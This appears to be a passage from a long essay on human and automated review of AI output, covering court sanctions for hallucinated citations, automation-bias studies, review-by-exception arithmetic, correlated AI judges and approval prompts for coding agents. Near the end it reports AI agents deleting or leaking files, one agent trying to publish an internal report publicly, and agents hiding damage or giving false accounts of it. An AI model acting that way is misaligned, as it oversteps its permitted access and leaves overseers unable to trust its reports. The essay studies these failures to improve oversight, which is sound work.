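Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions in which someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. At the end of 2025 it contained about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list tripled in less than ten months, growing by about five cases a day.

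It includes people who represented themselves, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases.

Courts have punished lawyers in several ways:

- In Delaware, a judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each, as described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.
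- In Massachusetts, a judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
- In New York, a judge ended the case as a penalty and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
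- In Florida, a court found at least 46 invented items in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and made a referral to the state bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

Clients can have much more at stake. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal of a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

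Some of these penalties are too small to make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who thinks only about money. Suppose a document cites 20 cases, each takes five minutes to look up and read, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $500, which saves money only if skipping the check carries more than a one in six chance of a $3,000 fine. A lawyer's reputation is worth far more than the fine, but someone who believes the AI is reliable won't expect to lose it.

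Liability also takes effect too late to stop a bad document. A QP signs a batch after others have checked it, and the batch stays in quarantine until it is signed. A court accepts a document when the lawyer files it, and the signature may be the only check it has had. When several lawyers sign, each may assume that another read it. The third lawyer in the Delaware case received the document at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors, and the judge imposed no fine.

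People who know the risk can still miss errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. When told that quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the errors.

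One American state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This may remind some lawyers to check, but it mostly has them repeat a promise they have already made. Specialist research tools don't remove the need to check either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such tools invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of answers.

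These cases show that a simple, well-publicised mistake can go uncorrected thousands of times when nothing but liability forces people to check. They don't show that liability is useless, because Charlotin's list wouldn't include a lawyer who checked every citation for fear of a fine.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed decisions even faster than the mortgage staff in the robo-signing scandal. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the journalists Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 using a system called PXDX. Internal records showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

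The system compared the code for a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for that diagnosis, and did not use a language model. If a claim didn't match the list, the system put it in a group for a doctor to deny. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that signing off 50 at a time took about ten seconds.

Nobody outside the company can say how many denials were wrong. Even where two codes really didn't match, the patient's records might have shown why the test was necessary, and the doctors didn't open them. Appeals would have exposed some mistakes, but Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

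Cigna disputes the criticism. It says the system uses simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that the company had promised them a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

The doctors' signatures gave the denials medical authority, even though the doctors did not know the patients' cases. The matching itself was uniform enough to approve as a process. Cigna could have tested the list of codes, had doctors read a random sample of denials in full, and told patients that a computer had made the decision.

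### Military targets

Maven is an American military system that uses AI to find possible targets in images and other data. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described a targeting officer who could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which reduces the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. In the army's tests, people correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so the officer had good reason to check each target carefully. The article does not give the number of mistakes the officer approved.

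Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the system about 90% accurate, and that the army then approved its wide use. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

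If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people, and checking a person's sex would reveal hardly any of those errors. The sample gave the officers a fair idea of the error rate, but it couldn't show which names were wrong or settle whether such a rate was acceptable when the consequence was death.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify members of armed groups, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

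### Why people accept a wrong answer

Reviewers in these cases were short of time, but automation bias can also affect people who have plenty of time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

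Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, scores in the affected cases were about 23 percentage points lower, twice the overall difference. The doctors did not have to follow the advice or even read it.

An older experiment suggests that some training can make people who use AI less accurate. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a test in which consultants worked on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would miss a vital point in some interview notes. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with AI and 60% for those who had also been given an introduction to writing good prompts. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but they make other mistakes, and people may trust them more.

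Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

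A study by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, most closely resembles the office with AI-written letters. In it, 20 doctors used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without changing a word. They checked 18 messages, far fewer than a letter reviewer sees in a day.

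### Where human review helped

The people who improved weak drafts in Merali's trial fit a wider pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. An office should therefore compare its reviewers with the model on each kind of letter, because reviewers may add a lot to letters about unusual injuries but nothing to letters about late parcels.

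Breast screening shows that AI and expert readers can work well together even at high volume. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) describe a Swedish trial that split more than 105,000 women into two groups of almost equal size. In one group, software scored each woman's images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read the images in the usual way without AI. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings, with hardly any more false alarms.

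The trial didn't measure how the software would have performed alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists added. But the radiologists had two advantages over someone who checks a finished letter. They could examine the same images as the software, and they had spent years learning to judge such images. A reviewer who sees only the letter can't check its facts. Showing the customer's account and original complaint beside it would at least let the reviewer spot a wrong refund.

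The lawyers in New York who found false citations that the signing lawyer had missed were also reviewing AI output. They had the same access to published decisions as he did, but they had a reason to hope the document was wrong. An office could create a similar motive by giving a second team a random sample of approved letters and judging that team by the real errors it finds.

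## Automatic checks and review of exceptions only

An office still has to choose which letters its reviewers read, however well it motivates them. Medicines factories face a similar choice with batch records, which can run to hundreds of pages of entries, nearly all unremarkable. In review by exception, software compares every entry with its limits, and people examine only the entries outside them.

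### Reading only the departures in a batch record

Suppose the approved drying time for the paracetamol powder is 40 to 50 minutes. With a paper record, a reviewer reads "46 minutes", sees that it is acceptable and goes on to the next entry. With an electronic batch record, the dryer can send the time straight to the record, and software checks it against the approved range. A reviewer then doesn't need to read an entry of 46 minutes, but would still review one of 63 minutes.

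The medicines maker Sanofi Genzyme has completed more than 28,000 batch records since 2014 using equipment readings transferred in this way, according to OSIsoft, which supplied the software. The system reviewed over 24,000 of them automatically. People only have to check critical values typed by hand and events that the software flags. OSIsoft says this saved more than 11,000 hours, or about 27 minutes per automatically reviewed record. However, OSIsoft has a commercial interest in these results and does not report how many faults the software missed.

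The factory has to do a lot of work first. SG Systems Global's *Batch Review by Exception (BRBE)*, a guide from another software vendor, explains that each weight, setting and signature must be in its own data field, because rules can't test a scanned page. The factory must also validate the rules, for instance by entering a drying time of 63 minutes and confirming that the software flags it. If the approved time changes, the rule must change too. Inspectors will ask how the company defines an exception and how the QP knows that the rules are still suitable. *Draft Annex 11 Section 14* explains that a draft revision of the EU's rules on computerised systems would require regular reviews to confirm that such software is still validated.

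Companies can introduce the method gradually. In the approach described in PharmTech's *Review by Exception*, people first read the full record on a screen, then shorter reports that contain only the exceptions. In the last stage, staff resolve each exception as soon as it occurs, so they can question the operator that afternoon instead of three weeks later.

A rule can flag only what someone thought to test for. The contaminated valsartan would have produced no exception for NDMA, because no limit for NDMA existed. If an operator types 46 minutes when the dryer ran for 63, the software will not catch the wrong entry, and a human reviewer probably won't either.

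### Certifying a batch despite a deviation

The QP doesn't have to reject a batch because of an exception. If the deviation was unexpected, as when the dryer ran too long, the QP may certify the batch once staff have corrected the cause and judged any effect negligible. The European Commission also requires the ingredients, packaging and tablets to meet their registered specifications.

Staff must also consider whether to add the batch to the programme that stores tablets and retests them over time, since overdried tablets might pass today and crumble in a year. For biological medicines, which come from living sources, they must allow for the possibility that any departure from the approved process could have unexpected effects. If a dryer overruns every week, the company can't keep treating the overruns as unexpected deviations. It may need to apply for a change to the marketing authorisation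 if it wants to keep making the product that way.

An office could treat flagged letters similarly. Suppose the delivery database failed to respond and the AI system used yesterday's copy. If the delivery date in the letter is still correct, the reviewer could release the letter, but someone should repair the connection. If the date is wrong, the letter fails its specification and the reviewer may not release it. An approval screen with only "yes" and "no" buttons would not record the cause of the problem.

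### The arithmetic of flagging

Suppose the office that produces 10,000 letters a day puts an automatic checker in front of its reviewers. Letters that the checker doesn't flag go straight to customers. Five quantities determine the result:

- N is the number of outputs;
- p is the share that are wrong;
- r is the flag recall, the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags;
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that it flags;
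- s is reviewer sensitivity, as in the sampling formulas.

The checker flags Npr wrong outputs and N(1 − p)f good ones. A wrong output is stopped only if the checker flags it and the reviewer then recognises the error, which happens with probability rs. So:

outputs sent to people = N[pr + (1 − p)f]

errors released = Np(1 − rs)

If 1% of 10,000 letters contain errors, 100 are bad. A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of the bad letters and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so people would read 585 letters. Reviewers with 80% sensitivity would catch 72 of the 90 bad letters they read and miss 18. With the 10 that the checker missed, 28 bad letters would be released.

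At five minutes a letter, reviewing only the flagged letters takes about eight reviewers, compared with 139 to read everything. Reading everything with the same sensitivity would still release 20 bad letters a day. Reviewing only the flagged letters therefore avoids 94% of the reading but releases eight more bad letters a day. The increase may be smaller, because about 15% of the flagged letters are bad, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

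The flag recall matters most for the errors released:

| Flag recall (r) | Letters sent to people | Errors never flagged | Errors flagged but missed | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 594 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 90% | 585 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 70% | 565 | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| 50% | 545 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 20% | 515 | 80 | 4 | 84 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of errors released quadruples but the reviewers' workload falls by only 13%, so they would hardly notice that the checker had stopped working. Even perfect reviewers would let 50 errors through if the checker's recall were 50%, because they don't see the errors it misses.

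The office has to measure recall separately. It can run letters with known errors through the checker, which takes little staff time because nobody has to read them. It should also have people read a random sample of the unflagged letters, in case real errors differ from the planted ones. If recall had dropped to 50%, a sample of 299 unflagged letters would contain at least one bad letter about 80% of the time.

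### Disagreement and tired reviewers

These formulas assume that everyone agrees which outputs are wrong. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this assumption on 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled each one as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model then labelled them again in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer.

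The three roles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. All three were AI personas, so the score doesn't measure how much people would disagree. But their disagreement illustrates a problem with measuring a checker's recall, which depends on whose labels count as correct. An office should decide what counts as an error before it measures anything.

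Turan also simulated a reviewer who works perfectly up to a set number of reviews and then gets worse with each further one. With that limit set at 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when 64% of all actions were sent for review, and 57% got through when every action was sent. The increase follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers.

The same could happen with letters. Suppose the office makes its checker stricter, which raises its recall to 97% but also raises its false-alarm rate to 20%. Reviewers now receive 2,077 letters instead of 585. If their sensitivity stays the same, the number of errors released falls from 28 to 22. If the heavier workload cuts their sensitivity to 60%, the number rises to 42.

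### Using a model's confidence

One simple check flags an AI model's lowest-confidence outputs. Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, companies would record the model's confidence in each prediction during testing and set a suitable threshold. They would also consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

Having a person review only the answers a model is least confident about can work well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test in which the model answered 1,218 questions and made 89 errors (7.3%). Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 2.6%. A person who checked the other 243 answers would have seen 64 of the 89 errors (72%). The most confident 35%, or 427 answers, contained no errors, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be about 0.7%.

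Confidence ratings are much less useful for choosing which outputs to review when a model rates nearly all of them highly. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that read cancer patients' treatment histories and decided whether each change of drugs began a new course of treatment. The model rated its confidence at eight or more out of ten for 96% of its decisions.

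They replaced this rating with a record of how often doctors had overturned similar decisions. If doctors have checked n decisions of one kind and overturned e of them, then:

estimated chance of error = (e + 4π) ÷ (n + 4)

Here π is a starting estimate, based on how consistently doctors have judged that kind of treatment change. If π is 25% and doctors have overturned one of 16 decisions, the estimate falls to 10%. The starting estimate counts for less as doctors check more cases.

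In simulations with 136 patients whom doctors had already assessed, leaving no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected mistake required doctors to review 82% of patients when they chose them at random, 62% when they started with the model's least confident cases, and 45% with the new method. Even if they had known exactly where the errors were, they would have had to review 30%. All the simulations used the same patients, who had the same disease, so the savings may differ elsewhere. But an office that records which letters its reviewers reject already has this kind of evidence, and may find that letters about exchanged goods fail far more often than letters about late parcels, however confident the model is about both.

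A threshold that worked on past cases can also fail on new ones. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model on invented business decisions, including whether to release payments and how to contain security threats. Even after the researchers adjusted the model's confidence scores to match its accuracy, the system missed the error target they had set in advance. It accepted some wrong security decisions that had high confidence scores.

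### Code changes that skip human review

Meta uses risk thresholds at a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviewed about 535,000 code changes and merged about 332,000 of them.

For changes written by AI, RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A model then predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only the safest 20% or 50% can continue, depending on the source's record. Finally, a language model reads the code, and the change goes to a person if the model finds any sign of risk. Some changes come from runbooks, which are standing instructions for Meta's coding agent on how to do one kind of task. Meta limits how many changes from each runbook can be merged per day, and a runbook must have caused no incidents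 in the previous 60 days.

Changes that follow a fixed recipe, such as replacing one command with another everywhere, can skip the individual AI review. People approve the recipe once, much as a factory validates a process. AI-written changes are still reviewed individually because each one may be different.

Changes that RADAR approved caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. A fairer test would have people also review a random sample of the changes RADAR approves, and count the problems they find.

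Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. The other 40% would not be flagged, so Meta needs the later checks to find them.

### AI reviewers that share the writer's mistakes

A language model can read every letter or code change and flag the ones that seem wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The reviewer found known bugs more often in code written by people than in code written by the model. When it commented on a change, the author altered the code 53% of the time for human-written changes and 46% for AI-written ones.

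OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that keeps interrupting them. This makes sense for a tool that assists a human reviewer, but it would be a poor choice for one that decides which changes no person will read, since the errors it misses would get no human review. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

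Models can catch some of their own errors when asked to review their work. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a logic solver, a program that can prove whether a particular fault is possible, to identify 89 pieces of AI-written code with security holes. It then asked each model to review its own code. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21%).

A second, different model may notice errors that the first misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96.

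GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 planted errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two, so it may have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and may have matched some wrongly. Even so, the mixed pair missed 65 errors, which would be far too many for a checker that decides which outputs people read.

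Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers and measured how far their errors coincided. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

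Ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two styles of prompt, had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 5%, and the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors.

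Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make accurate judges all seem wrong on the same items. But studies of other tasks have found the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved. Using a different kind of model as the judge doesn't necessarily help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made many of the same errors as language models.

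The office therefore needs to measure flag recall on errors its own AI system made, because errors invented by staff may be much easier for the checker to catch. If the checker repeated 60% of the writing model's mistakes, its recall would be 40%, and the office would release 68 bad letters a day instead of 28. Adding weaker models does not easily solve this. When Hossain and colleagues combined 11 strong and weak judges, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the judges' majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models alone.

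### Proofs that a computer can check

Automatic checking works best when a machine can check the whole output. In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify. Each proof consists of small steps written in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier steps or from agreed starting assumptions. The checker therefore flags effectively 100% of errors of logic, and it raises no false alarms on a correct and complete proof.

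The proof checker applies fixed rules and doesn't assess whether a step looks plausible, so it doesn't matter whether it has the same blind spots as the AI system. The length of the proof also matters little to the people involved, because they don't need to read a million steps, just as a QP doesn't need to examine 300,000 tablets.

They do need to check that the computer proved the right statement. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this can write a formal statement other than the one they intended, and a valid proof of it won't settle the original question. They should also check that the proof adds no assumptions and has no steps marked to be filled in later.

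The checker could contain a bug, but the part that verifies the steps can be a fairly small program, which experts can examine once and then use for thousands of proofs. They can also run a proof through a second checker written by someone else.

Somebody still has to read each proven statement that people intend to rely on, even if an AI system proves 10,000 different statements a day. Proof saves more time when one statement covers many outputs. For example, a proof that a program always sorts a list correctly covers every list it will ever sort.

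### Which work has a complete specification

Most office work has no formal statement of what a correct result would be, though parts of it often do:

| Work | What a machine can check completely | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Staff timetable | Whether every shift is covered and nobody is in two places at once | Whether the rules leave out something important |
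| Computer program | Whether it meets a formal specification, if there is one and a proof is feasible | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| Refund letter | Whether the amount matches the accounts | Whether the customer deserves a refund, and whether the explanation is clear |
| Summary of a patient's notes | Whether every medicine it names is in the notes | Whether it leaves out something the doctor needs |

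Ordinary software tests are weaker than a proof because they try only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on the next customer's data. The check on the refund letter can also miss a wrong amount if a clerk entered that amount in the accounts.

An office can still gain a lot by separating the parts that a machine can check completely. Suppose that 60 of its 100 bad letters each day contain a wrong amount, which a comparison with the accounts always catches. The other 40 have wording errors, and an AI checker flags 75% of those. Together, the two checks flag 90% of the bad letters, as in the first example. If people review all the flagged letters, they miss 12 of the wrong amounts, and the office releases 28 bad letters. If software corrects the amounts without a reviewer, the office releases only 16.

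## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent's actions take effect while it works, so they often can't be held for checking beforehand or corrected afterwards. A refund letter can be held while software compares it with the accounts, and if a wrong one goes out, the office can write to the customer again. Similarly, a company holds a medicine batch until the QP signs for it and can recall it afterwards.

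### Holding a batch and getting it back

Quarantine has few drawbacks for paracetamol tablets. They take up warehouse space and lose a few weeks of a long shelf life, but a QP who has doubts about a batch can review it again a few days later.

Certification can still be wrong, so the company also needs a way to get the tablets back. *Chapter 8* (2014), the part of the European Commission's GMP guide on complaints and recalls, requires the company to be able to start a recall promptly and at any time. If patients are in danger, it may have to start one before anyone knows the cause of the defect or how many batches have it. The people who decide on a recall should normally be independent of sales and marketing.

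The people handling a drug recall need records of which customers received each batch and how much, with telephone numbers for outside office hours. They should also consider whether other batches have the same fault. At the end of the recall, the company compares the quantity it delivered with the quantity it recovered. It should test these arrangements periodically and consider rehearsing a recall. The European Commission also wants the company to be able to quickly identify any Qualified Person (QP) who signed for the batch.

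EMA's *Chapter 2* gives the agency's 2025 figures for medicines that the EU approves centrally. EMA received 553 reports of suspected defects that year. Investigations confirmed 167, and companies recalled batches of 11 medicines. From 2021 to 2025, there were 925 confirmed defects and 50 recalls. Three of the recalls were class 1, which covers defects that pose a life-threatening or serious risk. EMA doesn't report how many batches QPs certified, so these figures don't give an error rate.

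A recall can't recover tablets that patients have already swallowed. MHRA's *A Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (2026) explains that most recalls are class 2 or 3, which rarely extend to patients because stopping treatment may be riskier than the defect. A British class 2 recall requires action within 48 hours, according to European Pharmaceutical Review (2025). During an investigation, the company may also have to return its remaining stock to quarantine.

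### Why an agent's work is harder to hold

Suppose the office asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, delete the old files and email 400 customers whose details are incomplete. The agent needs the result of each step to choose the next, so holding any step for a day delays all the later ones.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If 50 independent steps are each 99.5% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.995^50, or about 78%, so more than one task in five would contain a mistake. For 99% of tasks to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be about 99.98% reliable.

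Real steps usually depend on one another. This can help, because an agent that gets an error message may try again, but it can also let mistakes spread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, that early errors compound over later steps in long plans that nobody can check against a right answer. If the agent matches customers to the wrong addresses in step 4, it can carry out all 46 later steps correctly and still send 400 people someone else's details. A person who approved only the last step would see a well-written email and might not notice the mistake.

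Whether an action is sensible may also depend on the steps before it. The same command to delete old files is sensible if the agent copied them successfully and disastrous if it didn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Programmers publish files there every day, and only the earlier steps showed that this one was internal. An automatic check blocked the action.

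Some effects of an AI agent's actions are permanent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing access to files. Some described only a weakness, but 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% were at least partly irreversible, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. If an agent leaks a password, the office can change it but can't take back any information the recipient saw in the meantime.

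The office can't rely on the agent to report the damage either. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of what had happened.

### What people do with approval prompts

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which makes the agent ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask by default before every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

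Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports had both problems. A prompt might name a script, for example, without showing what the script does, so even a careful user couldn't make an informed decision.

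People rarely file a public report when an agent works properly, so the study can't show how often approval fails. An AI agent also did much of the sorting by cause, though the researchers checked its work. Still, the 80 cases suggest that many users had stopped reviewing altogether, and clearer prompts wouldn't help users who never see them.

Anthropic reports that users who see approval prompts approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

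To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the command was meant to be obvious. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong address, are probably harder to spot.

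Suppose a supervisor checks every step of the 50-step task and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, which the agent then does correctly. Answering those 50 prompts raises the chance of a task without mistakes from 78% to about 81%.

Many users respond by reducing the number of approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. Some of these experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, but an office that relies on approval prompts should find out how many of its employees still get them.

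### More requests than anyone can answer

Reid and colleagues list failures that can arise when several agents work together, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene." Figures from OpenAI show how quickly this could happen.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and change some of them without permission. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 720 of a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex needed permission.

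If one supervisor oversaw 20 such agents, each taking 400 actions an hour, the agents would ask for permission 576 times an hour at OpenAI's rate, or about once every six seconds. The supervisor would have less time for each request than the reviewer who had to sign 4,000 letters a day had for each letter, and would also have to remember what all 20 agents were doing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's actions also makes people worse at approving them. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge whether each step is safe and keep track of everything the agent has done. The more the agent does, the less the user practises the skills needed to notice a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

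The paper recommends that developers build in pauses at important points and help users understand what the agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate people in the overseer's job, train them to recognise fatigue and let them keep practising the underlying work. These recommendations are based on earlier research, and the paper doesn't test them on agents. Rotation and practice also take working time, which the office may have hoped to save by using agents.

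AI companies have instead given most of the approvals to a second AI model. In OpenAI's sample, the second model approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At that rate, the supervisor of 20 agents would get two or three requests an hour.

This is review by exception applied to actions, so it depends on what share of dangerous actions the second model flags. OpenAI's model caught about 90% of invented cases in which an agent went further than it should have. Anthropic's model caught 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. If Anthropic's model caught the same share of bad steps in the 50-step task, the chance of completing the task without a mistake would be about 97%.

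Willison, a software developer who agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their system gives no guarantee and isn't designed to protect against a model that hides its intentions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so their tasks may have differed. Both companies sell these agents and benefit if customers feel safe letting them work unsupervised. Even so, the testers' results make it hard to argue that asking users to approve every action is safer. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans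 in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Signing before the work starts

A person can also sign for something larger than one action. Suppose the agent would ask permission for 20 of its 50 steps, and a busy supervisor takes 15 minutes to answer each request. The alternatives differ greatly in how long the agent waits:

| What the person signs | Time the agent waits | Example |
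|---|---|---|
| Each action | 5 hours | Claude Code's earlier default |
| A plan | 15 minutes | Claude Code's plan approval |
| A set of permissions | 15 minutes, plus 15 for each exception | Codex |
| A staged result | None, but its changes wait for review | YoloFS, a research prototype |
| The finished work | None | Code changes at Adobe and Nuro |

These times exclude the reading, which takes longer for a plan or a finished product than for one command.

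People seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but a plan does show the purpose of the work and the order of the steps. A supervisor could see, for example, that the agent would delete the old files before checking the copies.

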